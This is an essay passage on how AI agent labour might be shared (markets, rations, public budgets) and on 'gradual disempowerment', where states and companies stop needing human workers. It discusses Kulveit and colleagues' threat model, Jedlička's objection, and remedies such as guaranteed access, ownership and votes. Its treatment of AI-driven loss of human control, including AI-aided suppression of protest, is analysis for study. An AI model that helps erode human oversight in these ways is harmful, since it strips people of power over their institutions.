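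### People with no hours of their own

If a fifth person, E, joins the example with no income, E has zero weight in the market, as under any other rule that gives E nothing. E's goals then count only if someone who has hours uses some on them, or if a public budget funds them.

Children mostly depend on their parents for AI labour. If A and D each spend a quarter of their market hours on a child's education, A's child gets 20 hours and D's gets 5, so the children inherit their parents' weights. A ration could give each child its own hours. If D has one child and the others have none, each person, including the child, gets 24 hours, so D's household gets 48. Parents would presumably have to manage small children's hours, and some would use those hours for themselves.

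Foreigners can get more AI labour under a market than under an equal ration, because a seller will take anyone's money, whereas a national ration or free service usually excludes people abroad. If four more people lived abroad, a worldwide ration of the 120 hours would give everyone 15 hours instead of 30, so A, B, C and D would have little reason to vote for it. Sharp and colleagues expect that governments could also restrict the quality of agents, as they already do with chips, by selling other countries versions that plan less well or act less independently.

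Future generations can't buy, queue, register or vote. People alive today care about their descendants, and investors will pay for some research that takes decades, but both effects are limited. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a benefit worth $100 in 50 years is worth less than $9 to an investor now. A government can use a lower rate for its research budget, and can appoint someone to represent people who don't yet exist. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them.

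Animals are in a similar position, except that the people who control their lives often have interests that conflict with the animals' own. An agent that serves a pet owner may look for a cure for the pet, and one that serves a farmer may look for ways to keep more hens in the same barn. None of the rules prevents the second use, and raising the farmer's ration makes it easier. Animal welfare laws and charities with their own agents could help. A developer's limits could also help if the duty of care that OpenAI describes, which means attending to the circumstances of those affected, extends to animals.

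A public budget can represent everyone in this group, but citizens decide the size of the budget, so people who hold no hours depend on the goodwill of those who do.

### When states and companies no longer need workers

Most adults have had bargaining power because others needed their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has kept institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could end it even if no AI system rebels and no group plots to take power.

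People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid orders they would refuse. Officials and judges soften bad rules when they apply them. It is easy to overlook how much depends on people being needed, because no modern society has run without human workers.

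AI weakens people's influence over both companies and states. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what households want. But households get most of their money from work, and if that income goes elsewhere, companies will produce for whoever receives it. A state that taxes data centres instead of workers loses little by neglecting people. A company or country that keeps humans in charge may lose to rivals that don't, so even leaders who dislike the trend have a reason to go along with it.

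People might grow richer during this process. If D's income doubled while A's rose fivefold, D could buy more of most things, but A's weight in the market would rise from 16 to 40 times D's. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a precedent. These states live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The evidence on whether this weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tend to be less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions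 can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. This is somewhat reassuring for today's democracies.

Being needed also doesn't guarantee consideration. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people's labour, and several Gulf states depend on migrant workers who have few political rights. Doing necessary work seems to help people mainly when they can collectively refuse to do it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. They might do so well before the machines arrived, because expectations alone can change behaviour, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down.

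He is surely right that people would react, and that this makes a smooth decline unlikely. It is less certain that they would succeed. Past movements often won because strikes stopped production or soldiers refused to shoot, and AI would weaken both kinds of pressure. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but expect that a state with advanced AI might predict it and stop it before it had any effect. The objection is strongest for the next several years, while companies and armies still need people.

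### Access, ownership and votes as remedies

Suppose D has a guaranteed 30 agent-hours a week but no job. D's agents could check official decisions, find allies and prepare a court case, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But workers have power because others lose something when they stop working. If D stops using the 30 hours, only D loses anything. Guaranteed access therefore helps people use the power they already have but gives them little new power.

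Ownership gives D an income that doesn't depend on work and perhaps a shareholder's vote. D still relies on courts and police to enforce that ownership, and owning the wrong assets helps little. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. D can also lose ground if their capital grows more slowly than other people's. If D's capital grows by 3 per cent a year and A's by 8 per cent, A's wealth relative to D's rises 2.6-fold in 20 years. A share that grows with the whole economy's capital, as universal basic capital would provide, avoids this.

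Votes give everybody the same weight, whatever they earn or own, and don't depend on anyone's labour. In the running example, B, C and D could outvote A. But elections could continue while mattering less, because politicians might rely on AI for advice, drafting laws and interpreting existing ones. Equal votes also mean less if, as Lovén warns, political influence depends on which model a citizen can run. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would solve this, since AI could also shape voters' opinions.

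The three remedies work better together. Votes can protect the payments, ownership can support people whose party has lost, and access can help voters understand what they are voting on. All three still depend on whether the people who control the police and the army accept election results and court rulings. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems replace them, the nearest substitute is a limit built into the model, such as a refusal to help with mass surveillance or to act against a court. Who writes that limit and who can remove it may then matter more for D than the number of hours in D's ration.

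### Access that a government can withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on redistributed AI wealth lose their economic influence over the government, while the government gains influence over them. The government could cut off one protester, attach conditions to everybody's hours of AI labour, or let the quality of the free model decline.

Governments can already cut people off from private money. In 2022 it took Canada only days to have banks freeze the accounts of people involved in the trucker protests. A federal court ruled two years later that the emergency measures had been unjustified. Someone who lost access to the AI agents that handled their job applications, medical appointments and legal appeals would have even more trouble waiting for a judgment, or preparing the case.

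Alaska shows that even a very popular general entitlement can be cut. Since 1982 the state, which has no income tax, has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, so each person got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend.

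A law on AI access could draw on both cases. It could forbid officials to suspend a person's access without a prior court order, put the size of the entitlement in the constitution, and pay for it from a fund outside the yearly budget. People could also keep a small open model on their own hardware for emergencies. A determined government could still get around these protections, but it would have to do so openly and against more opposition. Citizens will find it easier to win these protections while employers still need workers who can strike.
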